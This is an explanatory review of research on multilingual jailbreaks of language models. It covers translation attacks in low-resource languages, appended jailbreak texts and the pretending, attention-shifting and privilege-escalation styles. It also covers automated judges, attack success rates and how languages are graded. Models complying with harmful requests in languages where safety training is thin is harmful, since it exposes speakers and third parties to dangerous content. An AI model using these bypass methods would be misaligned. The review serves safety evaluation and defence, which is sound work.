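# Automated assessment of multilingual jailbreak vulnerability in large language models

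## What a multilingual jailbreak test measures

A multilingual jailbreak test checks whether a language model refuses harmful requests as reliably in one language as in another. The tester gives the model the same set of harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or building a weapon, in English and several other languages, and counts how often it gives real help in each. If the count is near zero in English but high in Zulu, the model is much less safe in Zulu, and testing only in English would have missed this. Researchers began publishing such tests in 2023. Even a modest test produces thousands of answers, many in languages the researchers cannot read, so software does much of the translating and often labels the answers too.

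Developers train these models in two broad stages, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes for GPT-4, the model at the centre of the first multilingual tests. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text from the internet. Much of that text is not in English, and the model learns to read and write many languages, including some with little text online. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller amount of chosen material. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. Fine-tuning includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reported that an early GPT-4 with few safety measures could produce hate speech and content useful for planning attacks, and that the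 released version was much safer in most cases.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help that its safety training should make it refuse. The best-known jailbreaks are long and contrived, and often involve role play. A translation jailbreak just puts the request into another language without changing its meaning.

### Mismatched generalization

A model may refuse a request in one language and follow it in another, even if it understands both versions. The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which calls it mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model ends up with abilities that its safety training never covered. When a prompt draws on one of these abilities, the model can follow the request but may not refuse it.

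Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits, which large models had learned to read during pretraining. GPT-4 would act on encoded requests of a kind it refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues listed translation as another example of the same failure. They also noted that developers had claimed safety training generalizes across languages, and advised caution about how far it does.

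The explanation requires that the model know the language well enough to help and that its safety training not carry over to that language. A model that barely knows the language will probably deflect, giving an answer that neither refuses nor helps. If the explanation is right, harmful answers should therefore peak among languages that the model can use but its safety training doesn't reach, rather than rise steadily as languages get rarer.

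### The first tests

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful English instructions, into twelve languages. Four of these (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani) are low-resource, meaning that little text and few language tools exist for them. Another four are medium-resource and four are high-resource. The researchers sent each translated instruction to GPT-4 with nothing added, then used Google Translate to turn the answer back into English. A person labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or unclear. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that got a harmful answer.

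The rate in English was 0.96%, or five instructions out of 520. The paper's best-known figure, 79%, counts an instruction as a success if any one of four low-resource languages drew a harmful answer, as though an attacker tried all four and kept whichever worked. Counting this way can only raise the rate. Individually, the rates were 53.08% for Zulu, 43.08% for Scots Gaelic, 28.85% for Hmong and 15.96% for Guarani, an average of about 35%. The fair comparison is therefore between 1% for English and at most 53% for a low-resource language, which is still a very large gap. No medium- or high-resource language exceeded 13.27%.

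The Hmong result illustrates the two conditions. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong prompts, so its safety training had little effect in that language. But in two thirds of its answers, it neither refused nor helped. When prompted in Hmong or Guarani, GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English.

It is unclear how much harm the "harmful" answers could have done. Yong and colleagues set a fairly low bar, with labellers counting an on-topic answer as harmful if it encouraged the harmful intent or offered at least one step toward the goal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and found the answers generally vacuous or incoherent. The original paper had printed the alarming opening of one answer about explosives, but when Souly and colleagues read GPT-4's answers in full, they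 found no usable information on explosives. They gave examples but no corrected rate, so it is hard to say how far the 43% should fall. It is safer to read it as the share of requests that GPT-4 went along with in Scots Gaelic than as the share where it would have helped anyone.

At about the same time, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study with milder results in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They began with a pilot of 15 prompts taken from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and machine-translated into 30 languages. They graded how well-resourced each language was by its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers rose from about 11% in the high-resource languages to about 55% in the low-resource ones. This often-quoted rise is based on only 15 prompts, all written specifically to get past safety training.

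The main study added 300 prompts to the original 15, taken from Anthropic's records of people trying to elicit harmful output from a model. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages, and the resulting set, which covers ten languages including English, is called MultiJail. GPT-4 served as the automated judge and labelled each answer after Google Translate had translated it into English. The rates of harmful answers were much lower than on the original 15 prompts. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 0.63% of prompts in English, 4.34% in high-resource languages, 11.32% in medium-resource languages and 14.92% in low-resource languages. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.95%, 3.60%, 4.13% and 10.16%.

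Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, that conclusion depends heavily on Bengali, which had a rate of 28.25%. The rates for Swahili and Javanese, the other two low-resource languages, were 7.94% and 8.57%, well below the 18.10% for Thai, a medium-resource language. The pattern is more consistent for GPT-4, which did worse in each of the three low-resource languages than in any other language tested.

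Ten per cent and 79% look like contradictory findings about GPT-4. They mostly are not. Both groups tested the same version of the model, and English and five other languages appear in both studies:

| Language | Harmful answers from GPT-4, Yong and colleagues | Harmful answers from GPT-4, Deng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
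| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |

The results agree closely given that the requests, translators and labellers all differed, with Thai the main exception. Most of the difference between the headline figures probably comes from the any-language count and from Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which MultiJail does not include.

### The ordinary speaker and the attacker

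Deng and colleagues distinguished two scenarios in which a model's weaker safeguards in some languages matter. In the unintentional scenario, people using their own language encounter harmful content without trying to bypass safeguards. Their example is a question about hiding self-harm, which ChatGPT handled safely in English and Chinese but tended to answer unsafely in Thai and Swahili. In the intentional scenario, an attacker chooses a language because the safeguards in it are weak.

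The test imitated an attacker by attaching a widely shared English jailbreak text to every translated prompt. Across the nine non-English languages, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe responses rose from 10.19% to 80.92%, and GPT-4's from 5.96% to 40.71%. The attached text accounted for most of these higher rates. In English, it raised ChatGPT's rate from 0.63% to 72.06% and GPT-4's from 0.95% to 28.25%. With the text attached, translating the request added about 9 points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4, and the differences between high-, medium- and low-resource languages nearly disappeared for ChatGPT.

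Results for translated prompts alone aren't comparable to results for translated prompts with jailbreak text attached. ChatGPT's rate for Swahili was 7.94% with the plain prompt and 83.49% with the jailbreak text. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) compares the 83.49% with its own results for translation alone, when the matching figure is 7.94%. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) repeats the 83.49% without mentioning the added text. Translation alone works far less well on many newer models. Marx and Dunaiski found harmful answers to at most 10% of single translated prompts for every model except DeepSeek, whose worst rate was 17.4%, in Zulu.

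A plain translated prompt is the same text whether it comes from an attacker or an ordinary speaker of the language, so the test by Yong and colleagues is relevant to both. An attacker can try one language after another, so the relevant measure is how many prompts succeed in at least one language, though the attacker also needs an answer good enough to use. For a Zulu speaker who isn't switching between languages, the success rate in Zulu matters, and even a useless answer can do damage if it encourages self-harm.

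### How far thin safety training explains the gap

Yong and colleagues acknowledged that their test showed how translation gets past the safeguards but not why. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4's safety data, so the evidence for mismatched generalization is indirect. OpenAI did report that the outside experts who probed GPT-4 before release typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. The imbalance is easier to see in public safety datasets. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 of them for Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that the data tended to be sparser and less well checked in the lower-resource languages, though not on every measure. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

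Some protection carries over from English. Otherwise, GPT-4 could hardly have refused 99% of the Italian prompts and 81% of the Bengali ones, unless OpenAI had trained it on refusals in each language. *All Languages Matter* (2023), another early study of ChatGPT and other models, also found that English safety training generalized to some extent, though models still gave more unsafe answers in other languages. A language's safety-training coverage is how far safety training protects that language, either directly or through this kind of transfer.

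The obvious remedy is to add the missing data, but attempts to do so have had conflicting results. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on just 500 short examples spread over the ten MultiJail languages, and its average rate of harmful answers fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. Accuracy on general language tasks dropped as the share of safety examples grew. *The Language Barrier* (2024) describes a similar attempt using translated human preference data. Training in a high-resource language lowered the rate of harmful answers in that language, but training in a low-resource language brought little or no improvement. Safety examples may help only when the model has already learned the language reasonably well in pretraining, but neither study tested that.

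In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 572 translated harmful prompts. The models complied with between 57% and 83% of them in Yoruba, against less than 10% in English. The researchers then compared the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. The internal signal associated with refusing looked much the same in every language, so the models seem to have a way of refusing in other languages too. But they were worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, which formed two distinct groups in English and blurred together in other languages.

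That fits mismatched generalization, but the explanation is incomplete. By the researchers' measure, one model separated harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 83% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher Yoruba score to the Yoruba prompts forming a tight cluster, which raises the score even when the harmful and harmless groups lie close together.

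### The five steps of an assessment

A jailbreak test records only what comes out of the model, so a score by itself cannot settle between these causes. It also depends on every choice the tester made on the way to it, and mistakes carry forward. A garbled translation draws a confused answer, the confused answer does not count as harmful, and the language ends up looking safer than it is. The studies above, for all their differences, share the same five steps:

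1. Choose the languages, usually so that they span high, medium and low resource levels.
2. Prepare the prompts, which means picking a set of harmful requests and translating it, by machine or with native speakers.
3. Collect the answers by sending every prompt to the model under the same settings. Both 2023 studies used the least random setting, so that chance would play little part.
4. Label each answer as a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection. A person or an automated judge can do this, often working from an English translation of the answer.
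5. Compute the attack success rate for each language and compare it with the rate in English and in the other languages.

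## One automated framework from start to finish

In *A Framework to Assess Multilingual Vulnerabilities of LLMs*, Tang, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2025) automated nearly all of these steps. Their software translates English questions into seven other languages, sends them to a model and has an automated judge score the answers. They concluded that models refuse less often in low-resource languages, but that the answers are often too incoherent to be dangerous. If so, the 2023 results are less worrying than they look.

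Tang and colleagues tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5, and three open models from Meta (Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion). All six date from 2024 or earlier and have since been replaced by newer generations, so the scores are out of date. The method is still worth following closely, partly because the five-page paper includes enough numbers for a reader to test its conclusion.

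### Questions, translations and jailbreak styles

The eight languages were English, Chinese and Hindi (which Tang and colleagues graded as high-resource), Korean and Thai (medium), and Bengali, Javanese and Sinhala (low). They graded by number of speakers, so the low grade doesn't fit Bengali, which is widely spoken.

Tang and colleagues took their questions from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which has 40, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policies prohibited at the time. They used six of the eight categories: illegal activities, harmful content, fraud, adult content, privacy violations and political campaigning.

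Political campaigning was an odd category to include, because Liu, Deng and colleagues had already found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the campaigning questions in all 1,950 attempts on each model. They inferred that OpenAI was not restricting the topic at all, and drew no further conclusions from the result. In the newer test, GPT-4 scored only 0.50 for refusing these questions and Gemini 0.58, on a scale where 1 is best. Tang and colleagues agree that telling someone how to use data in a campaign does little harm, but they still include the category in their averages. Without it, GPT-4's average across categories would rise from 0.89 to 0.96 and Gemini's from 0.93 to almost 1.

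Tang and colleagues translated the questions into the other languages with Google Translate. They then applied three styles of jailbreak, which Liu, Deng and colleagues had identified by sorting 78 jailbreak texts from a public website. Pretending, which appeared in nearly all 78 texts, puts the question inside a role play or a piece of fiction. Attention shifting disguises the question as a different task, such as continuing a story. Privilege escalation tries to get the model to act as if its restrictions no longer apply.

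Tang and colleagues don't say whether their scores for each language cover plain questions, jailbreaks or both. They also report each model's scores for six question categories and three jailbreak styles. For all six models, a weighted average of the mean category score (about 85%) and the mean style score (about 15%) comes within 0.01 of the English score. So the scores for each language probably combine mostly plain questions with some jailbreaks, and the category and style scores probably cover English only. This makes the language scores hard to compare with the 2023 results for plain prompts, and readers can't tell how the jailbreak styles worked in Bengali or Sinhala.

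Even in English, some of the jailbreak results are strange. Attention shifting lowered GPT-3.5's refusal score to 0.26, as a jailbreak should. But Llama 3, which averaged 0.19 across the question categories, scored 0.88 with attention shifting. Llama 3 probably gave confused responses that the judge scored as refusals, rather than refusing far more often. Liu, Deng and colleagues had noticed something similar in ChatGPT, which sometimes responded to a jailbreak disguised as a program by explaining the program.

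### How G-Eval reaches a score

The judge in this framework uses G-Eval, a method for grading text with a language model. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, developed it at Microsoft to grade news summaries and chatbot replies. It works in four steps:

1. A person describes the task and defines what to grade. For a summary this might be coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The judge model writes its own instructions for grading. For coherence, GPT-4 wrote that one should find the article's main points, check that the summary presents them in a logical order and then choose a score.
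3. The judge model receives the description, these instructions and the text, and fills in a form that asks only for a score.
4. The software looks at how probable each possible score was, and takes the average weighted by those probabilities.

Written out for a five-point scale, the last step is

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

where p(3), for example, is the probability that the judge model gives a 3. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses the same weighting on a scale from 0 to 100, has a simple example. If the judge model has a 60% chance of answering 30 and a 40% chance of answering 40, the score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34. Liu, Iter and colleagues added the weighting because models asked for a score nearly always give a whole number, and often the same one, so that many texts tie. GPT-4 did not reveal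 its probabilities at the time. They therefore asked it for a score 20 times and used the share of times it gave each number.

The weighting and the self-written instructions help a little. On a standard set of summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average correlation of 0.514 with human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). The correlation was 0.502 without the weighting and 0.500 without the instructions. Most of the performance came from GPT-4 itself, so a G-Eval judge is probably about as good as the model behind it. Liu, Iter and colleagues tested G-Eval only on English text and did not test it on refusals or harmful content.

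Tang and colleagues had their judge score each answer from 0 to 1 on three measures, where higher is better: rejection (whether the answer refuses), relevance (whether it fits the question), and legality, which they also call legitimacy (whether it is free of harmful or illegal content). They don't name the judge model, give the wording of its criteria, or explain how they arrived at a scale from 0 to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook that describes G-Eval, divides the score by its maximum. On a scale from 1 to 5, the lowest possible result would then be 0.2, but Tang and colleagues report scores as low as 0.01, so they must have used a different method.

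The framework's "rejection rate" is an average rejection score, not the share of questions the model refused. An average of 0.5 could mean that the model refused half the questions outright, or that the judge was unsure about every answer. Subtracting the score from 1 doesn't give an attack success rate either, because any answer that isn't a refusal lowers the score, even an off-topic one.

### Rejection scores in eight languages

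These are the average rejection scores:

| Language | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Chinese | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Hindi | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Korean | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Thai | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
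| Bengali | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Javanese | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sinhala | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.91 |

GPT-4's average score falls from 0.83 in the high-resource languages to 0.53 in the low-resource ones, and almost half of that fall comes from Sinhala. GPT-4 scored 0.69 in Bengali, about the same as in Thai, and 0.64 in Javanese, but only 0.27 in Sinhala. Without Sinhala, its low-resource average would be about 0.67, and GPT-3.5's would rise from 0.49 to about 0.63. For both models, the low-resource average combines a moderate decline in Bengali and Javanese with a much larger one in Sinhala.

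The Llama 2 models weakened much sooner. The smaller one scored 0.78 in English and 0.38 in Chinese, so its refusals were already unreliable in a language with abundant online text. The larger one held up better in Chinese and Korean but dropped to 0.29 in Thai.

Gemini 1.5 averaged 0.88 in both the high-resource and the low-resource languages, and its best single score was in Sinhala. Tang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to Gemini's ability to handle very long inputs, or to extensive safety training. Handling long inputs seems unlikely to matter for questions a sentence long. Gemini's result also suggests that bad translation is at most part of the explanation for GPT-4's sharp drop in Sinhala. Both models received the same machine translations, and Gemini could hardly have recognised and refused nearly all of the questions if they had been unintelligible.

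Tang and colleagues say that Llama 3 did worst at every resource level, but in their table it scored higher than the Llama 2 models in low-resource languages, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.28 and 0.26. Llama 3 was also the only model whose score rose substantially as language resources decreased. It scored 0.25 in English and 0.52 in Sinhala, which, taken at face value, means it was about twice as good at refusing harmful requests in Sinhala.

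### Testing the claim that the answers were harmless

Tang and colleagues base their reassuring conclusion on the relevance scores. In one of their examples, a model asked in Chinese how to bug someone's phone answered with polite ways to call someone. The judge correctly gave this a rejection score of 0.02, since the model had not refused, but nobody could use the answer to bug a phone. Such an answer is a deflection in this report's terms, and Tang and colleagues argue that many apparent failures in low-resource languages are deflections.

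These are the relevance scores:

| Language | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Chinese | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Hindi | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Korean | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Thai | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
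| Bengali | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Javanese | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Sinhala | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

A refusal counts as relevant if it responds to the question, so Gemini could refuse almost everything and still score above 0.8 for relevance. A high score therefore doesn't imply harm, but a low score does limit it, because an answer has to be on topic to help with a harmful request.

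That allows a rough test if the scores are treated as shares of answers. An answer can be harmful only if it is relevant and not a refusal, so the share that could be harmful is no larger than either of those shares. For GPT-4 in Sinhala, 73% of answers weren't refusals but only 14% were relevant, so at most 14% could have been harmful. The limit in Sinhala is 4% for GPT-3.5 and 1% for the Llama models. If the relevance scores are sound, Tang and colleagues are right about Sinhala, and right about the Llama models in all three low-resource languages.

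The limits are much looser for the GPT models in Bengali and Javanese. GPT-4 left 31% of the Bengali questions unrefused, and 49% of its Bengali answers were relevant. The share of harmful answers could have been anywhere from zero, if all the relevant answers were refusals, to 31%, if every unrefused answer was relevant. The upper limit for Javanese is 36%. The averages don't show which answers were both unrefused and relevant, but Tang and colleagues had both scores for every answer and could have counted them. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* deals with the same problem by also scoring each answer for coherence, to filter out nonsense that might otherwise look like misbehaviour.

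The legality score is meant to measure harm directly, but it mostly duplicates the rejection score. GPT-3.5's legality and rejection scores differ by no more than 0.08 in any language. In Sinhala, its legality score was 0.24 and its relevance score was 0.04. The judge therefore rated most of its Sinhala answers as both irrelevant to the question and harmful or illegal. It may have given low legality scores to gibberish, or it may have failed to recognise relevant Sinhala answers, some of which really were harmful. The first explanation seems more plausible to me, but the scores can't confirm it, and the conclusion about low risk depends on it.

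Tang and colleagues write that the relevance scores of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all stayed above 0.8 in high-resource languages such as English. But in their table GPT-4 scores 0.54 in English, lower than in Chinese, Hindi, Korean or Thai, so either the sentence or the table entry is wrong. If the entry is right, GPT-4's refusals may have been so short and generic that the judge didn't count them as responding to the question. Relevance would then depend partly on how a model words its refusals.

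A comparison of the two tables shows that Llama 3 almost certainly appeared to improve in Sinhala only because the judge scored nonsense as refusal. Gemini's refusals in Sinhala earned a relevance score of 0.82, so if Llama 3 had really refused about half of the Sinhala questions, its relevance score should have been far above 0.01.

Llama 3's relevance was only 0.18 even in English, which is suspiciously low for a model that Meta trained mainly on English. Meta released Llama 3 8B as a base model, which was only pretrained, and as an Instruct version with safety training. Tang and colleagues don't say which they used. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the Instruct version in *S-EVAL* and got very different results. In English, it answered 98% of the AdvBench prompts safely and had the lowest attack success rate of any model they tested across ten kinds of jailbreak, at 16.9%. If Tang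 and colleagues tested the base model, its low scores don't measure the effect of Meta's safety training.

### The human check

Tang and colleagues compared their judge with human raters in two of the eight languages, Chinese and Sinhala. For each language, three co-authors who spoke it natively scored a sample of 71 prompts, with answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. They also rated the translations, which averaged 4.7 out of 5 for Chinese and 3.4 for Sinhala.

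The correlations between the judge's rejection scores and the human ones were:

| Model | Chinese | Sinhala |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Four of the six correlations are high, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the check showed "strong alignment in most cases". But the framework is meant to find weaknesses in languages like Sinhala, where the judge's scores closely matched human judgments only for Gemini, which refused nearly everything in clear terms. For Llama 3, the judge's scores barely predicted what a native speaker would say.

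When the judge wavered between refusal and non-refusal, the native speakers often decided that Llama 3 had not refused. Tang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have mistaken Llama 3's answers for refusals because many of them repeated the question or made no sense. The speakers didn't always agree about what counted as a refusal, so some of the mismatch reflects unclear cases. If the judge made the same mistake with GPT-4, that model's true rejection score in Sinhala is lower than 0.27.

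A high correlation is also limited evidence of agreement, because it means only that the judge and the people ranked the answers similarly. A judge whose scores were all 0.2 too high would still correlate perfectly. For relevance and legality, Tang and colleagues measured the size of the differences instead. On the legality of GPT-4's Sinhala answers, the judge came within 1.5 points of the human score close to 70% of the time. Tang and colleagues don't state the scale, but if it ran from 1 to 5, being off by more than 1.5 points in roughly three answers out of ten would be a lot.

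Nobody checked the judge in Bengali or Javanese, where the claim of low risk is most in doubt, so the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Tang and colleagues drew. Several models largely failed to answer in Sinhala, which probably kept many responses from being useful even when the models didn't refuse. How often the GPT models gave real help in Bengali and Javanese remains unknown.

### What S-Eval and Mātṛkā automate

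Another framework, S-Eval, which Yuan and colleagues built at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, also automates the writing of the prompts. They trained Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat to write harmful requests and jailbreaks instead of refusing to. The resulting set has 220,000 prompts in Chinese and English and covers 102 kinds of risk. Because new prompts are easy to generate, testers can replace old ones as models learn to refuse them.

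To judge the answers, Yuan and colleagues trained a second copy of the same model on 100,000 answers that GPT-4 had labelled and specialists had corrected. The judge labels each answer safe or unsafe and explains why. On 2,000 human-labelled answers, its accuracy was 92% in Chinese and 88% in English, counting safe and unsafe answers equally. GPT-4-Turbo, given written instructions, scored 78% and 72%. All the test answers came from another Qwen model, so the judge may be less accurate on answers in a different style.

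To test other languages, Yuan and colleagues ran the prompts through Google Translate and translated the answers into English for the judge. GPT-4-Turbo answered 60.0% of the prompts safely in English, 54.7% in Bengali and 46.4% in Swahili. The English figure is low partly because the framework discards prompts that most models handle safely. ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, did well in Korean because the judge labelled its frequent irrelevant or repetitive answers safe. Tang and colleagues' judge did the opposite, mostly giving low legality scores to GPT-3.5's irrelevant Sinhala answers.

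*Mātṛkā* (Emani and Manjusha, 2025) leaves more of the work to people. Emani and Manjusha combined 270 existing questions in nine categories with known jailbreak texts. They used a Mistral model and Google Translate to produce versions in several languages, then edited the attack prompts by hand. Unlike those in the other two frameworks, many individual prompts mix languages. The judge was Llama Guard 4, a ready-made Meta model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Emani and Manjusha report no human check of its labels.

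Emani and Manjusha tested five open models with two sets of prompts. The first set mixed languages and added unusual symbols and extra demands about the answer, while the second mainly varied the prompt's structure. Attack success rates on the first set ranged from 1.1% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 63.3% for Mistral-Small-24B, and on the second from 4.8% to 48.1% for the same two models. Attacks from the first set succeeded more often against four of the five models, and Emani and Manjusha infer that mixing languages is harder to defend against than changing the structure. But the two sets also used different jailbreak texts, and some prompts in the second set mixed languages as well. Without the same jailbreaks in plain English for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the success was due to language.

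## Choosing languages by resource level and safety coverage

No tester can cover all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so most pick a few from each resource level. Ideally they would choose by safety-training coverage, but developers publish too little about it, so testers use resource level as a rough substitute. Researchers don't always assign a language to the same level, and one model can behave very differently in two languages at the same level.

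### Three ways to grade a language

Most jailbreak studies grade a language's resource level by its share of Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. Deng and colleagues classed a language as high-resource if its share was above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, applied the same cut-offs to 23 languages. They call the share a coarse proxy and use it because developers usually don't reveal the mix of languages in their pretraining data. Developers also filter web text and add other material, so a model's ability in a language may be better or worse than its share suggests.

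In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had, from 0 (almost no data of either kind) to 5 (plenty of both). They measured labelled data by the number of datasets listed for each language in two large catalogues, and unlabelled text by its number of Wikipedia articles.

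Tang and colleagues used a third measure, the number of speakers. The table grades four languages on all three measures. Its speaker counts are approximate and include second-language speakers.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Joshi class (0 to 5) | Speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean | Medium | 4 | 80 million |
| Bengali | Low | 3 | Over 250 million |
| Swahili | Low | 2 | Estimates run from under 100 million to over 200 million |
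| Sinhala | Low | 0 | 20 million |

Bengali has about three times as many speakers as Korean but ranks below it in both Common Crawl share and Joshi class. Bengali, Swahili and Sinhala are all low-resource by Common Crawl share, although Bengali is three Joshi classes above Sinhala. Bengali's share is close to the 0.1% cut-off, so a modest change in the archive could make it medium-resource. Swahili would rank far below Korean if only native speakers were counted, because most people who speak it learned it as a second language.

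These conflicts affect published averages. Yong, Menghini and Bach graded Bengali as medium-resource in their 2023 test, while Deng and colleagues graded it as low-resource. Both groups got harmful answers from GPT-4 to about 13% of Bengali prompts, so the same finding raised the medium-resource average in one study and the low-resource average in the other. *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024) uses Common Crawl but oddly labels Chinese low-resource, even though Chinese makes up well over 1% of that corpus.

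The best measure depends on the question. A language's share of web text most closely reflects what pretraining covered. The Joshi class is a better guide to how well translation software and automated judges are likely to work, though it dates from 2020 and some languages have gained datasets since. Speaker numbers are of little use for understanding the model, but they show how many people a weakness could affect.

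### What developers disclose about safety data

None of these measures covers safety training. The direct evidence would be a breakdown of how much safety data a developer used in each language, which outsiders seldom get. *The Language Barrier* points out, for example, that Meta didn't disclose the languages of the safety data when it released the chat version of Llama 2.

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined the top models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the answers they prefer. Of the 24 models with a published system report, 20 supported a wide range of languages. Only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to get harmful output from a model), though some of the other developers may have done this work without reporting it.

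The same paper reviews nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, which Yong, Ermis and colleagues found by searching for "safe" and "safety" in abstracts from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. After they removed irrelevant papers, 218 remained, and 169 studied only English. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied.

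Yong, Ermis and colleagues conclude that the imbalance between English-only papers and the rest has grown. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, but the gap widened because the whole field grew. By their counts, the English-only share fell from six papers out of seven to 77%. The review is only indirect evidence about safety-training coverage, because it covers published research and a company's private data could include many more languages. Still, developers draw on public datasets and methods, which are overwhelmingly English.

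Where a developer does name its languages, one can compare the list with test results. Meta officially supports eight languages in Llama 3.1: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. Wang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version and two other small models in 14 languages. These are some of the shares of harmful prompts that the models complied with:

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
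| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | High | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Dutch | High | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Chinese | High | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | High | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Arabic | Medium | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Thai | Medium | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | Medium | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | Low | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba fits the usual pattern of models doing worse in lower-resource languages, but the rest of the table mostly doesn't. All three models did worse in Japanese, a high-resource language, than in Arabic or Thai. They also did worse in Korean than in Thai, by 2 or 3 points for Qwen and Gemma and by 19 points for Llama. Thai is on Meta's list and Korean is not, so Meta's safety work in Thai probably explains much of Llama's larger gap. But Llama also did well in Dutch, which isn't on the list, complying with only 3.0% of the prompts.

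### More safety data or more pretraining

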